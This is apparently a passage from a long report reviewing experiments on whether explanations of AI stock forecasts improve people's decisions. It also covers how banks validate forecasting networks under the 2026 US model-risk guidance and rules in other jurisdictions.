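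When the model was confident, participants were right 52.5% of the time with Shapley values, 50.5% with the rule and 43.0% with similar days. When the model was not confident, they did best with no explanation, at 52.4%. The interaction between confidence and explanation style was statistically significant for Shapley values and rules. Cau and colleagues conclude that these two styles help people trust a confident model appropriately, and they advise hiding explanations when confidence is low.

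Their regression results make it possible to work out how often participants accepted each kind of call:

| Explanation | Confident: right / wrong calls accepted | Not confident: right / wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% / 63% | 46% / 37% |
| Similar days | 39% / 53% | 46% / 48% |
| Shapley values | 46% / 41% | 33% / 52% |
| Rule | 55% / 54% | 39% / 55% |

When the model was confident and people saw no explanation, they accepted far more wrong predictions than right ones. Shapley values removed that pattern but created a similar one when the model was not confident. Averaged over both levels of confidence, accuracy was about 46% in all four conditions, so the explanations hardly changed how many decisions people got wrong.

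The pattern probably comes from the small number of cases, since there is no obvious reason for people to prefer wrong calls. A few charts that looked ready to rise and then fell would be enough to produce it. Participants also ranked the explanation as less helpful than the chart and the prediction, at both levels of confidence. A firm wanting to follow the advice about hiding explanations would first have to check that its own model is right more often when it is more confident.

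*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) used a deep network and a longer task. Participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site started with three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 simulated days. They received 220 yen for taking part, and the best performers got a bonus of unstated size. Each day they placed an order after seeing only the chart, then saw the network's forecast and could change their order.

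The network read an image of the price chart and gave probabilities for a rise of more than 2%, a fall of more than 2%, or neither. The explanations consisted of a heat map of the chart for each outcome and two sentences in favour of it. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the sentences from the chart. It had no access to the network's calculation, so the sentences did not describe how the network had reached its forecast.

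In the preliminary experiment, 242 people finished the task. Some saw all nine items, some saw only the three that supported the most likely outcome, some saw the forecast alone, and some saw no AI output. Fukuchi and Yamada ran each version over two periods. The network was right 75% of the time in one period and 33% in the other, the rate expected from guessing among three outcomes.

When the forecasts were accurate, people who saw only the supporting explanations earned more than those who saw all nine, who did slightly worse than people who saw the forecast alone. In the inaccurate period the order reversed, and people who saw all nine did best. Both results are consistent with people following the forecast more when they see only reasons for it, and less when they see reasons for all three outcomes. Following the forecast more helps when it is good and hurts when it is bad.

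People shown the supporting explanations also did better than those shown only the forecast in the period when the forecasts were inaccurate, which is harder to explain by deference. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that the explanations gave people some insight into how reliable the network was. But everyone in a period traded the same share over the same 60 days, so who did well depended on a single price path. Each group had only about 30 people, and Fukuchi and Yamada report no significance tests for these comparisons.

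The main experiment used a program built to choose explanations by their effect on participants' orders. The program predicts how each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine items would change a participant's order. It then shows the combination it expects to bring the order closest to the trade recommended by a separate trading algorithm, without showing the recommendation itself. The predictions correlated only moderately (0.43) with what participants did.

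Of the 97 participants, 74 finished. In the accurate period, their orders followed the algorithm more closely and they generally earned more than the earlier groups, though they were behind for the first 16 days. In the inaccurate period, the program neither steered people nor helped them, and they did worse than those who had seen all nine items. Fukuchi and Yamada find it encouraging that people seemed to notice an unreliable AI and ignore it. However, ignoring it did not make them money, and how closely people followed the algorithm in that period had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they ended up with.

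A program that selects which explanations to show analysts improves their decisions only as far as the underlying algorithm's advice is worth following. Analysts would not know which explanations the program had withheld, so a supervisor might reasonably treat it as a persuasion tool.

### What a track record does without an explanation

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, gave participants a figure for the algorithm's accuracy but no explanations. In December 2020, the 288 participants, all students at Osaka University, saw charts of a year of prices for unnamed US shares and forecast each share's price 30 days ahead. They then saw the algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. They earned 500 yen plus a bonus of up to 1,200 yen, which fell as the error in one randomly chosen forecast rose.

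Half the students had a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9%, and half a bad one, with an average error of 18.4%. They all knew the figure. Some also did ten practice forecasts and learned their own average error, which was about 8%. Tse, Hanaki and Mao measured reliance as

(final forecast − initial forecast) / (algorithm's forecast − initial forecast)

A student who first says 100, sees the algorithm's 110 and settles on 105 has a reliance of 0.5. When students were free to choose any final number, average reliance was:

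| What students knew beforehand | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's average error | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Also their own error in practice | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Also the algorithm's error in practice | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students relied on the two algorithms almost equally, despite knowing that one had nearly four times the error of the other. An error of 18.4% meant little to them until they knew their own. Once they did, they cut their reliance on the bad algorithm by nearly two thirds. Two simple accuracy figures therefore helped these students tell a good algorithm from a bad one, whereas the explanations in Cau and colleagues' experiment did not help participants tell good individual calls from bad ones.

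Students still relied on the bad algorithm too much. In a version where they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, the bad algorithm raised their average error from 8.2% to 10.3% without practice, and from 6.6% to 7.8% with practice. The good algorithm lowered it from 6.8% to 6.1% after practice.

Giving some weight to a worse forecast can improve the final one, because errors can partly cancel. If the students' errors and the algorithm's were independent and unbiased, someone with errors of 8% would do best to give an algorithm with errors of 18.4% a weight of about 0.16. The students with practice used a weight close to this, yet their final forecasts were worse than their initial ones, evidently because the bad algorithm's errors did not cancel theirs.

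People can also learn about an algorithm by using it. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues had participants predict whether a share would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. With feedback after every round, participants came to judge their own ability more accurately and became less averse to the algorithm.

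An analyst would learn much less from forty rounds with a market model of realistic accuracy. An algorithm that is right 70% of the time gets 28 of 40 calls right on average, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the 20 expected from random guessing. A model that is right 55% of the time averages 22, which chance alone could easily produce. Good and bad models also differ far less in practice than in the Osaka experiment, so a firm can rarely give its analysts accuracy figures that are so clearly different.

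People may value an algorithm highly even when its record doesn't justify it. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants could buy advice on share prices from algorithms, financial experts or other participants. They offered the most for the algorithm's advice and relied on it as heavily as on the experts', although it was no more accurate than the alternatives. They also paid more than the advice was worth to them.

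### Reactions to the source of a forecast

Some experiments vary only the stated source of a forecast. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes work by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi with 3,600 US participants. In their main experiment, 1,800 people with some investing experience estimated the S&P 500's return over the next year, then read a forecast of 5% and answered again. The forecast text came from a real Goldman Sachs outlook, but Verdickt and Stradi attributed it to the bank's analysts, to those analysts with the help of an advanced AI model, or to the AI model alone. The five people whose estimates came closest to the actual return would each win €50.

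Participants revised their expectations less towards the forecast, and found it less credible, when they believed that the analysts had used AI. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to such forecasts than others did. Replacing "an advanced AI model" with ChatGPT did not make participants more receptive. In another experiment, participants learned the source only after giving their revised expectation, and they found the forecast less credible when the source turned out to be AI.

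In a fourth experiment, participants learned the name of the statistical method behind the forecast. They seemed to prefer "ordinary least squares", the usual way to fit a linear regression, to more complicated names such as "deep learning" or "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator". Under textbook assumptions, ordinary least squares is the best linear unbiased estimator, so participants must have been reacting at least partly to the name.

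Verdickt and Stradi measured trust, which can differ from good judgement. Participants answered the main experiment's questions in August 2024 and expected an average return of about 8.3%. The index then rose by about 15% over the next year, so anyone who trusted the 5% forecast and lowered their expectation ended up further from the actual return. One year's return doesn't make the forecast unreasonable, but it shows why lower trust doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions.

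*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports the opposite attitude to AI. In its three experiments, with 1,176 participants, people followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them. Yet most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser before seeing any advice. People may distrust the AI label but like the advice once they read it, which would be consistent with Verdickt and Stradi's result because they kept the text identical and changed only the label.

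Some field evidence also comes from banks and investment platforms. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports on a large European savings bank that sent customers investment advice from either an AI alone or an AI and a human banker, who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers followed the joint advice more closely, especially for riskier investments. People may therefore be more likely to accept a forecast if it has a human's name on it than if it comes with an explanation.

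Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, tested explanations on a real platform by showing some users how their personal profile had led to the recommended portfolio. Among desktop users who were already choosing a safer portfolio than the one recommended, the explanation led to even safer choices, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for their experience of the platform. Acceptance was more clearly associated with the device and the user's experience than with the explanation. Retail customers choosing a level of risk have a different task from analysts judging a forecast, but the result is a further reason not to expect explanations to raise acceptance in every setting.

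### How explanations change what people believe

People who read explanations may also change their own ideas about what drives the outcome. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Explainable AI and Users' Information Processing*, tested this with 607 lay participants in a simple lending game. Each participant could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger. Lenders received 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

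Participants saw ten characteristics of each borrower, such as patience, agreeableness and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and finally decided on the first ten borrowers again without the AI. In the middle stage, half the participants also saw LIME bars for the ten characteristics. No participants received feedback, and their pay depended on randomly chosen decisions.

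| Stage | Correct decisions, prediction only | Correct decisions, prediction and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After its withdrawal | 62.7% | 56.5% |

In *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, the supplement to the study, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz report that the AI was right about 69.8% of these borrowers. Participants relied on it too little here. They would have done better by following it every time, but the explanations made them follow it less.

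Most of the damage came from one characteristic, competitiveness. Participants already suspected that very competitive people would not repay, and the LIME bars showed competitiveness counting against repayment. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, participants who had seen the bars overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who had seen only the prediction. The AI had already counted competitiveness against these borrowers and still expected them to repay, so participants who overruled it were in effect counting competitiveness twice.

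An analyst could make the same mistake with a share. If a model forecasts a good return despite high volatility, its attribution will show a negative bar for volatility. An analyst who dislikes volatile shares may reject the forecast because of that bar, even though the forecast already includes the negative effect of volatility.

The effect lasted after the AI was removed. Participants who had seen the explanations gave competitiveness about two and a half times as much weight as at the start, and patience about 60% more. The explanations had strengthened beliefs they already held about both traits. At the start, participants had relied most on agreeableness, which the AI hardly used. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on the screen but returned to their old view afterwards.

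Bauer and colleagues' second study is the closest in this group to a test on professionals. They recruited 153 property experts through a German industry association and asked them to estimate the asking price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed in city, whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted for the Green party. The experts first stated how many euros they thought each feature added to or took off the price. Some then saw a model's price predictions, some saw the predictions with SHAP values in euros, and some had no help. Finally, the experts stated their beliefs again. The ten best performers each won €100 and a certificate.

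On average, experts who saw SHAP values changed their beliefs by €299, while the other two groups changed theirs by about €165. Bauer and colleagues model each final belief as a mixture:

final belief = w × initial belief + (1 − w) × SHAP value

Experts who saw the SHAP values put about 25 percentage points more weight on the explanation, and correspondingly less on their initial belief, than those who saw only predictions. For example, an expert who thought that a balcony added €200 and saw a SHAP value of €600 would shift their estimate by about €100 more than one who saw only predictions. The shift was about 50% stronger when the explanation agreed with the expert's belief about the direction of the effect. This difference disappeared for beliefs that experts held with little confidence.

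Professional experience therefore did not stop explanations from influencing these experts, and it may have made the influence more uneven, since experienced people tend to hold firmer beliefs. The experts may have been right to change their minds, because the model accounted for 72% of the variation in asking prices, which made its SHAP values reasonable evidence about the housing market. A model of monthly share returns accounts for less than 1% of the variation, so an analyst who changed their beliefs about momentum to match its SHAP values would have much weaker grounds.

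### When an answer is cheap to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a general account of these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct, and that most explanations don't help with this. A list of important inputs shows what the AI used, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell from the list whether the AI used those inputs well.

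In some tasks, an explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied such a task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

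Fok and Weld therefore disagree with Vasconcelos and colleagues less than their titles suggest. A path drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Explanations in factory inspection can be similarly easy to check. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, cite experiments in which heat maps on images of circuit boards raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. The heat maps showed inspectors where to look, and they could then see whether a component was missing.

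An analyst can't check a forecast this way, because the return is not yet known when the decision has to be made. The pattern in an attribution is also little help. When strong momentum raises a forecast, it looks like a trend that will continue. When weak momentum raises it, as in the LIME chart for Colgate-Palmolive, it looks like a rebound. An analyst who can explain both directions can't use the direction to catch a mistake.

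Even the outcome of a single call gives an analyst little evidence of whether a model has skill. Suppose the analyst thinks the model is equally likely to be right 55% of the time or to be no better than a coin toss. After one correct call, the probability that the model has skill rises only from 50% to 52.4%.

Analysts can, however, check the inputs. If an attribution points to a mistyped share count, for example, they can confirm the error in the company's filing.

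Suppose that four of the model's 100 calls rest on such errors, and that only one of the four turns out right. If the analyst finds all four, takes the other side and accepts everything else, the number of correct decisions rises from 55 to 57. This analyst accepts 98% of right calls and 93% of wrong ones, so even slight discernment can improve decisions when it comes from errors that someone can verify. The gain depends on how often bad inputs occur and how often the attribution highlights them, but none of the market experiments described here included planted errors to measure this.

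### Feeling that one understands

Many studies measure how well people think they understand a model, which is much easier than measuring their decisions. Truss and colleagues ran a study of this kind in August 2026 with 128 people from an online panel. Participants looked at charts produced by SHAP, LIME and other methods in seven situations, which included credit risk and factory inspection but not market forecasting. They saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model.

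On five-point scales, the text raised average self-rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants with the least experience of such charts gained the most. Almost all the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

Nobody tested whether participants understood the charts, or whether they trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. As well as explaining the chart, GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to describe the practical benefit and include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text about circuit boards quoted the rise from 88.6% to 96.3%. People may have trusted the prediction more because they had just read that the system works.

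An earlier experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as having them commit to their own answer first. These reduced over-reliance on the AI more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A firm that chooses an explanation tool by asking its analysts which one they like could easily choose a less effective one.

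### Professional analysts

The best field data on working analysts concern a research tool rather than explanations of forecasts. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added a generative AI system called Mercury to its platform, at no extra cost to subscribers. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language and have it draw charts from FactSet's data. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied 46,853 pairings of analysts' reports and companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period.

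Reports that cited FactSet came to use 26% more distinct sources, cover 24% more topics and apply 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But on average the analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered more complex sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day.

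Xue, Zhang and Zhu attribute the decline to limited attention. Reports that cited FactSet after the launch contained more conflicting positive and negative signals, and busy analysts may not have had time to weigh them. To test this, Xue, Zhang and Zhu trained a random forest to predict earnings from the same signals, together with company data and recent consensus forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall for these reports, even where the analysts' accuracy did. This suggests the information was still good but analysts had trouble using it.

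The study shows which analysts' reports cited FactSet, but not which analysts used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half after the launch, so the mix of analysts behind them may have changed in ways that the statistical controls miss. Reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no similar shift, so an industry-wide trend is a less likely explanation.

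The study suggests that explaining forecasts could add to analysts' workload. An attribution with 161 bars gives more information to someone who may already have too much, and the analysts with the least time to read it are the ones who most need a quick way to catch a bad forecast. Xue and colleagues recommend tools that rank and reconcile signals instead of returning more of them. They did not test such a tool or study explanations, so applying their findings to attributions is an inference.

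In a 2025 survey, 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research. Only 9% said it improved the accuracy of their forecasts, while 55% were worried about accuracy or bias. The survey measured what analysts believe about these tools, and the experiments above give several reasons to doubt that people can judge the tools' effects well.

Analysts may still be able to improve on a model's forecasts. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Sean Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI trained on public information beat most human analysts at forecasting share prices, but that humans kept an advantage where knowledge of a company's particular circumstances mattered. Forecasts that combined the two did well. Because the study combined them statistically, it shows that analysts have knowledge the model lacks, but it doesn't show that an explanation would help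 them decide when to use it.

No experiment described here randomly assigned professional analysts, traders or portfolio managers to receive a market forecast with or without an explanation and then measured their decisions. Cau and colleagues wrote in 2023 that studies of how explanations affect people in real stock trading were lacking, and Truss and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were still few tests with domain experts in any real task. The closest substitute is Bauer and colleagues' study of property experts, which mainly measured how the experts' beliefs changed.

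Results from lay participants can't be assumed to apply to professional analysts, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate how much explanations help. A professional is more likely to notice that a share count is wrong or that a merger has made last year's figures useless, but also has firmer opinions for an explanation to confirm. The students who forecast 20 unnamed charts for a few hundred yen had no clients, no career at stake and no colleagues to convince. Like the participants in the trading experiments, they judged one share at a time, whereas a fund's position in a share depends on how its forecast ranks among thousands.

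A direct test would be simple to design but would need many forecasts. A firm could show explanations for a random half of its forecasts, record each analyst's view before and after seeing the forecast, and count how many right and wrong forecasts the analyst accepts in each half. It would also need to compare the results with those of the model alone. If explanations raised accuracy from 55% to 57%, the firm would need about 5,000 forecasts with explanations and 5,000 without for the difference to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors, and more if many of the shares move together. A large investment firm produces that many forecasts within a few months, but few individual analysts review so many in a year.

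## How banks and asset managers validate forecasting models

Before analysts at a large bank see a forecast, a validator has usually checked the neural network behind it. The validator judges whether the bank should use the network at all, for what purpose and with how much money, rather than whether a particular share will rise.

In the United States, the main text on model validation is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The guidance is for banks, so independent asset managers need not follow it, but they could use the same steps.

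### One network, step by step

Suppose the asset-management arm of a large US bank wants to run a $5 billion fund with a network like Peng and Wang's.

The bank first enters the network in its model inventory, a register of the models it uses or is developing. The agencies ask for enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. A useful entry would list the owner, the purpose, the data suppliers and any prohibited uses. The bank also has to decide what counts as the model, since averaging ten networks and retraining them every year produces fifty sets of weights in five years. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing rules do not make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. One practical option is to register the training procedure as the model and test each yearly version as a change.

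Explaining a model's forecasts adds little to what a bank's model inventory provides. The inventory's list of inputs already shows whether, for example, three models use the same earnings data. Ranking the inputs by importance also shows how heavily each model relies on that data, which matters because one supplier's error could affect all three at once. The bank could learn much the same by deliberately introducing errors into the data and seeing which forecasts change.

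The bank then rates the network's materiality, which in SR 26-2 depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can measure it by portfolio size. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rate higher. A volatility forecast used to set trading limits might therefore outrank a return forecast used to pick shares. If the bank finds a model immaterial, it may only need to list it, monitor its performance and note what would make it material later.

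Materiality does not depend on whether anyone can read the model, so a three-input regression running the same $5 billion fund would be just as material. Readability matters, if at all, for what the agencies call inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. The bank can reduce its exposure by limiting how it uses the network, but not by explaining it. For example, the bank would have much less at stake if the network supplied only a tenth of the score that ranks the shares, or ran a $50 million fund instead.

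#### Is the design sound?

The validator next assesses conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and the tests run during development. In a regression, the validator can check whether each coefficient has the sign that economic theory predicts, but a neural network has no such coefficients. The agencies accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. They do not define these measures or specify how faithfully they must reflect the model, but SHAP values and permutation importance would presumably count.

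An explanation can expose an input that the model should not have. If a company's October return has leaked into the September data, it will probably rank near the top of any list of important inputs, and a validator can then check when the supplier published the figure. But an attribution can also make a broken model look orderly, as in Demirbaga and Xu's study. Comparing that model's accuracy with the accuracy in earlier studies would have signalled a problem without any need to examine how the model worked.

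Benchmarking can also show what the network adds to a readable model. Let Sₙ and S_b be the Sharpe ratios of the two long-short portfolios, and ρ the correlation between their returns. The part of the network's return that the benchmark does not account for has a Sharpe ratio of

(Sₙ − ρS_b) / √(1 − ρ²)

Gu and colleagues' network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, and their three-input regression had a ratio of 0.61. If the correlation between their returns were 0.5, the part of the network's returns that the regression does not explain would have a ratio of 1.21, and the bank would need just under three years of returns to expect a t-statistic of 2. If the network managed only 0.70 in live trading and the correlation were 0.9, the unexplained part would have a ratio of 0.35, and the bank would need 33 years of returns. A validator could then reasonably ask why the bank needs the network.

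Sensitivity tests change the inputs and record what happens to the positions. The validator might replace one supplier's data with last month's and count how many of the 500 shares in the top group drop out. If only 15 do, a late delivery is a minor problem, but if 200 do, the fund needs a rule for days when the data is late. Attributing a forecast to its inputs doesn't give this count, because the fund trades on how shares rank against each other. But nobody can test every combination of 161 inputs, and an attribution can suggest where to start. If two inputs overlap, the attribution may pick the wrong one, but the test will show the mistake.

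#### Does it work, and does it still work?

Outcome analysis compares forecasts with what happened, and monitoring repeats the comparison as markets, data and products change. The agencies leave each bank to set its own thresholds. Suppose this bank reviews the network whenever the fund loses money over twelve months. If yearly returns follow a bell curve, the chance of a review in any one year is:

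| True Sharpe ratio | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|
| 1.35 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0 (no skill) | 50% |

The alarm would go off for a respectable strategy in almost one year in three, and it would miss a worthless one in half of all years. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Banks therefore also monitor the inputs, which can reveal a problem before the returns do. In a network like Peng and Wang's, the company inputs are monthly ranks, which are spread evenly from top to bottom whatever happens in the market, so monitoring the distribution of each ranked input will detect almost nothing except missing data, which shows up as a cluster at the median. To detect other changes, a bank has to monitor the raw figures or the correlations between the ranks.

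Attributions can help interpret an alarm. After a bad month, they can show whether the worst positions depended on one supplier's figures, which the bank can then check. Over a longer period, performance-based Shapley values can show which groups of inputs have stopped contributing to performance, though the results will be noisy. The bank can then adjust the output by hand (an overlay), recalibrate the model or rebuild it.

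#### Who can say no?

Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Explanations help by giving people who did not build the network something to question. A portfolio manager who sees that the network favours companies with falling earnings can ask why. The agencies expect business managers to raise such questions, especially when results are unexpected.

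If a bar chart makes people more willing to accept a wrong forecast, as the experiments on explanations suggest, it may also make a reviewer less critical of a weak model. A second team could instead build a rival model from the same data, so that reviewers can study the shares on which the two models disagree most. That costs more, but it doesn't require anyone to trust an attribution. Neither approach helps if the reviewers report to the fund's manager and can't delay the model's launch.

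The bank can approve the network with conditions. It might limit the network to one fund, cap its weight in the score, exclude companies that have received a takeover bid and require a new review after each retraining. SR 26-2 also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. The bank should then inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

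### What the United States changed in 2026

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, compares the new text with the old one. The main differences are:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Broadly, any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using theories, techniques and assumptions | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic, such as in spreadsheets, is excluded |
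| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC set one of $1 billion in 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed frequency |
| Board | Approves policies and reviews them yearly | No specific duties; clear roles and accountability |
| Suppliers' models | Evidence from the supplier, independent validation, contingency plans | Understanding, validation and monitoring; no explicit contingency plans |
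| Force | Non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | Non-compliance does not lead to supervisory criticism |

The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has many complex models. Despite the last row of the table, supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. On 27 August, the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule with the FDIC on such practices, which revises this ground for action too.

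The new definition can treat two methods differently even when they behave alike. Nagel's simple momentum rule fits in a spreadsheet and might not count as a model, while the 12,000-feature regression it largely reproduces clearly would. A bank that followed the definition strictly could validate the complicated version of a strategy but not the simple one.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also rescinded the most explicit US text on explainability that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, a 2021 booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners. The booklet told examiners to assess whether banks' model ratings took explainability into account. For models whose conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, it also required them to judge whether the level of explainability suited the use. SR 26-2 itself mentions interpretability measures once, as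 an option.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, including networks that forecast returns from numerical data. The boundary is awkward for forecasts based on news, because RoBERTa, which scores an article without generating text, would probably be covered, while a generative model that labels the same article "negative" would be excluded. Banks still have to decide on suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes.

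The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, in which it calls AI "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. A footnote refers examiners to the April guidance for models that are neither generative nor agentic. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks, and explainability is one of several factors, along with reversibility and autonomy, that a bank could consider when it rates a use.

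The OCC suggests rating these systems by the consequences of failure and the authority people give them, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. For return forecasts, this approach would give more weight to how much the network can trade than to how many layers it has.

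#### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the new text think the 2011 guidance had become too rigid. The law firm Davis Polk writes that it was widely seen as overly prescriptive yet unclear in key areas, and that examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. Sullivan & Cromwell expects the new text to reduce the compliance burden and let banks focus on the models that matter. There is a good case for this, since validators have less time for a model that runs $5 billion if they spend a week on a trivial one. However, both firms advise banks, and neither offers data on how much validation work the old rules wasted.

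Most of the criticism concerns what the agencies left out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers are left to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that banks must still face the risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

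Related policies make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Supervisors have continued to ask questions in the meantime. In June, PYMNTS (2026), in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, cited a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

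For a return-forecasting network, the removal of the yearly review from the guidance matters more than the gap around generative AI. A bank that retrains its network every year has new weights to check every year, and the old review schedule happened to match. The bank can still review the network yearly, but a validator who wants to delay a new version can no longer cite a yearly review in the guidance and has to persuade colleagues without it.

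### Britain, Canada and Asia

In May 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published SS1/23, a supervisory statement of model-risk principles for banks, which took effect a year later. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the minimum they must hold against losses, but cover those banks' other models too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the PRA explicitly counts a lack of explainability among the factors that make a model complex. A neural network that nobody can explain may therefore be placed in a higher risk tier and face more demanding validation than a regression used for the same purpose. The PRA also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users.

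In SR 26-2, complexity likewise adds to inherent risk, but the agencies don't say whether poor explainability counts as complexity. A US bank could therefore rate a network as less risky than a British bank would, though it might give the same rating because of the network's size.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. The 2023 draft went further than most guidance on explanation. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it explicitly expected validation to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand the model. For the return-forecasting network, those stakeholders might include a portfolio manager who has never trained a neural network, so a validator would need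 to do more than show that the forecasts beat a benchmark.

Countries differ most on models from outside suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts validation based on the best information available, and the US agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or method. Under the UAE rule, a bank would probably have to reject a deep network whose supplier keeps the design secret, however well the network performed.

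The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. In an earlier review, the authority found a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI output. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative language models in November 2024. The commission treats their use for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk and expects validation, continued testing and human review of the output. A bank that uses a model to read news could therefore face specific demands in Hong Kong even if SR 26-2 does not cover that model in New York.

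The Swiss supervisor FINMA looks more closely at explainability when a firm has to justify decisions to investors, clients or auditors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA assesses what drives an application or how it behaves under different conditions. The latter is close to a sensitivity test, so a firm may be able to meet part of a demand for explainability without an attribution.

### Whether performance can excuse a poor explanation

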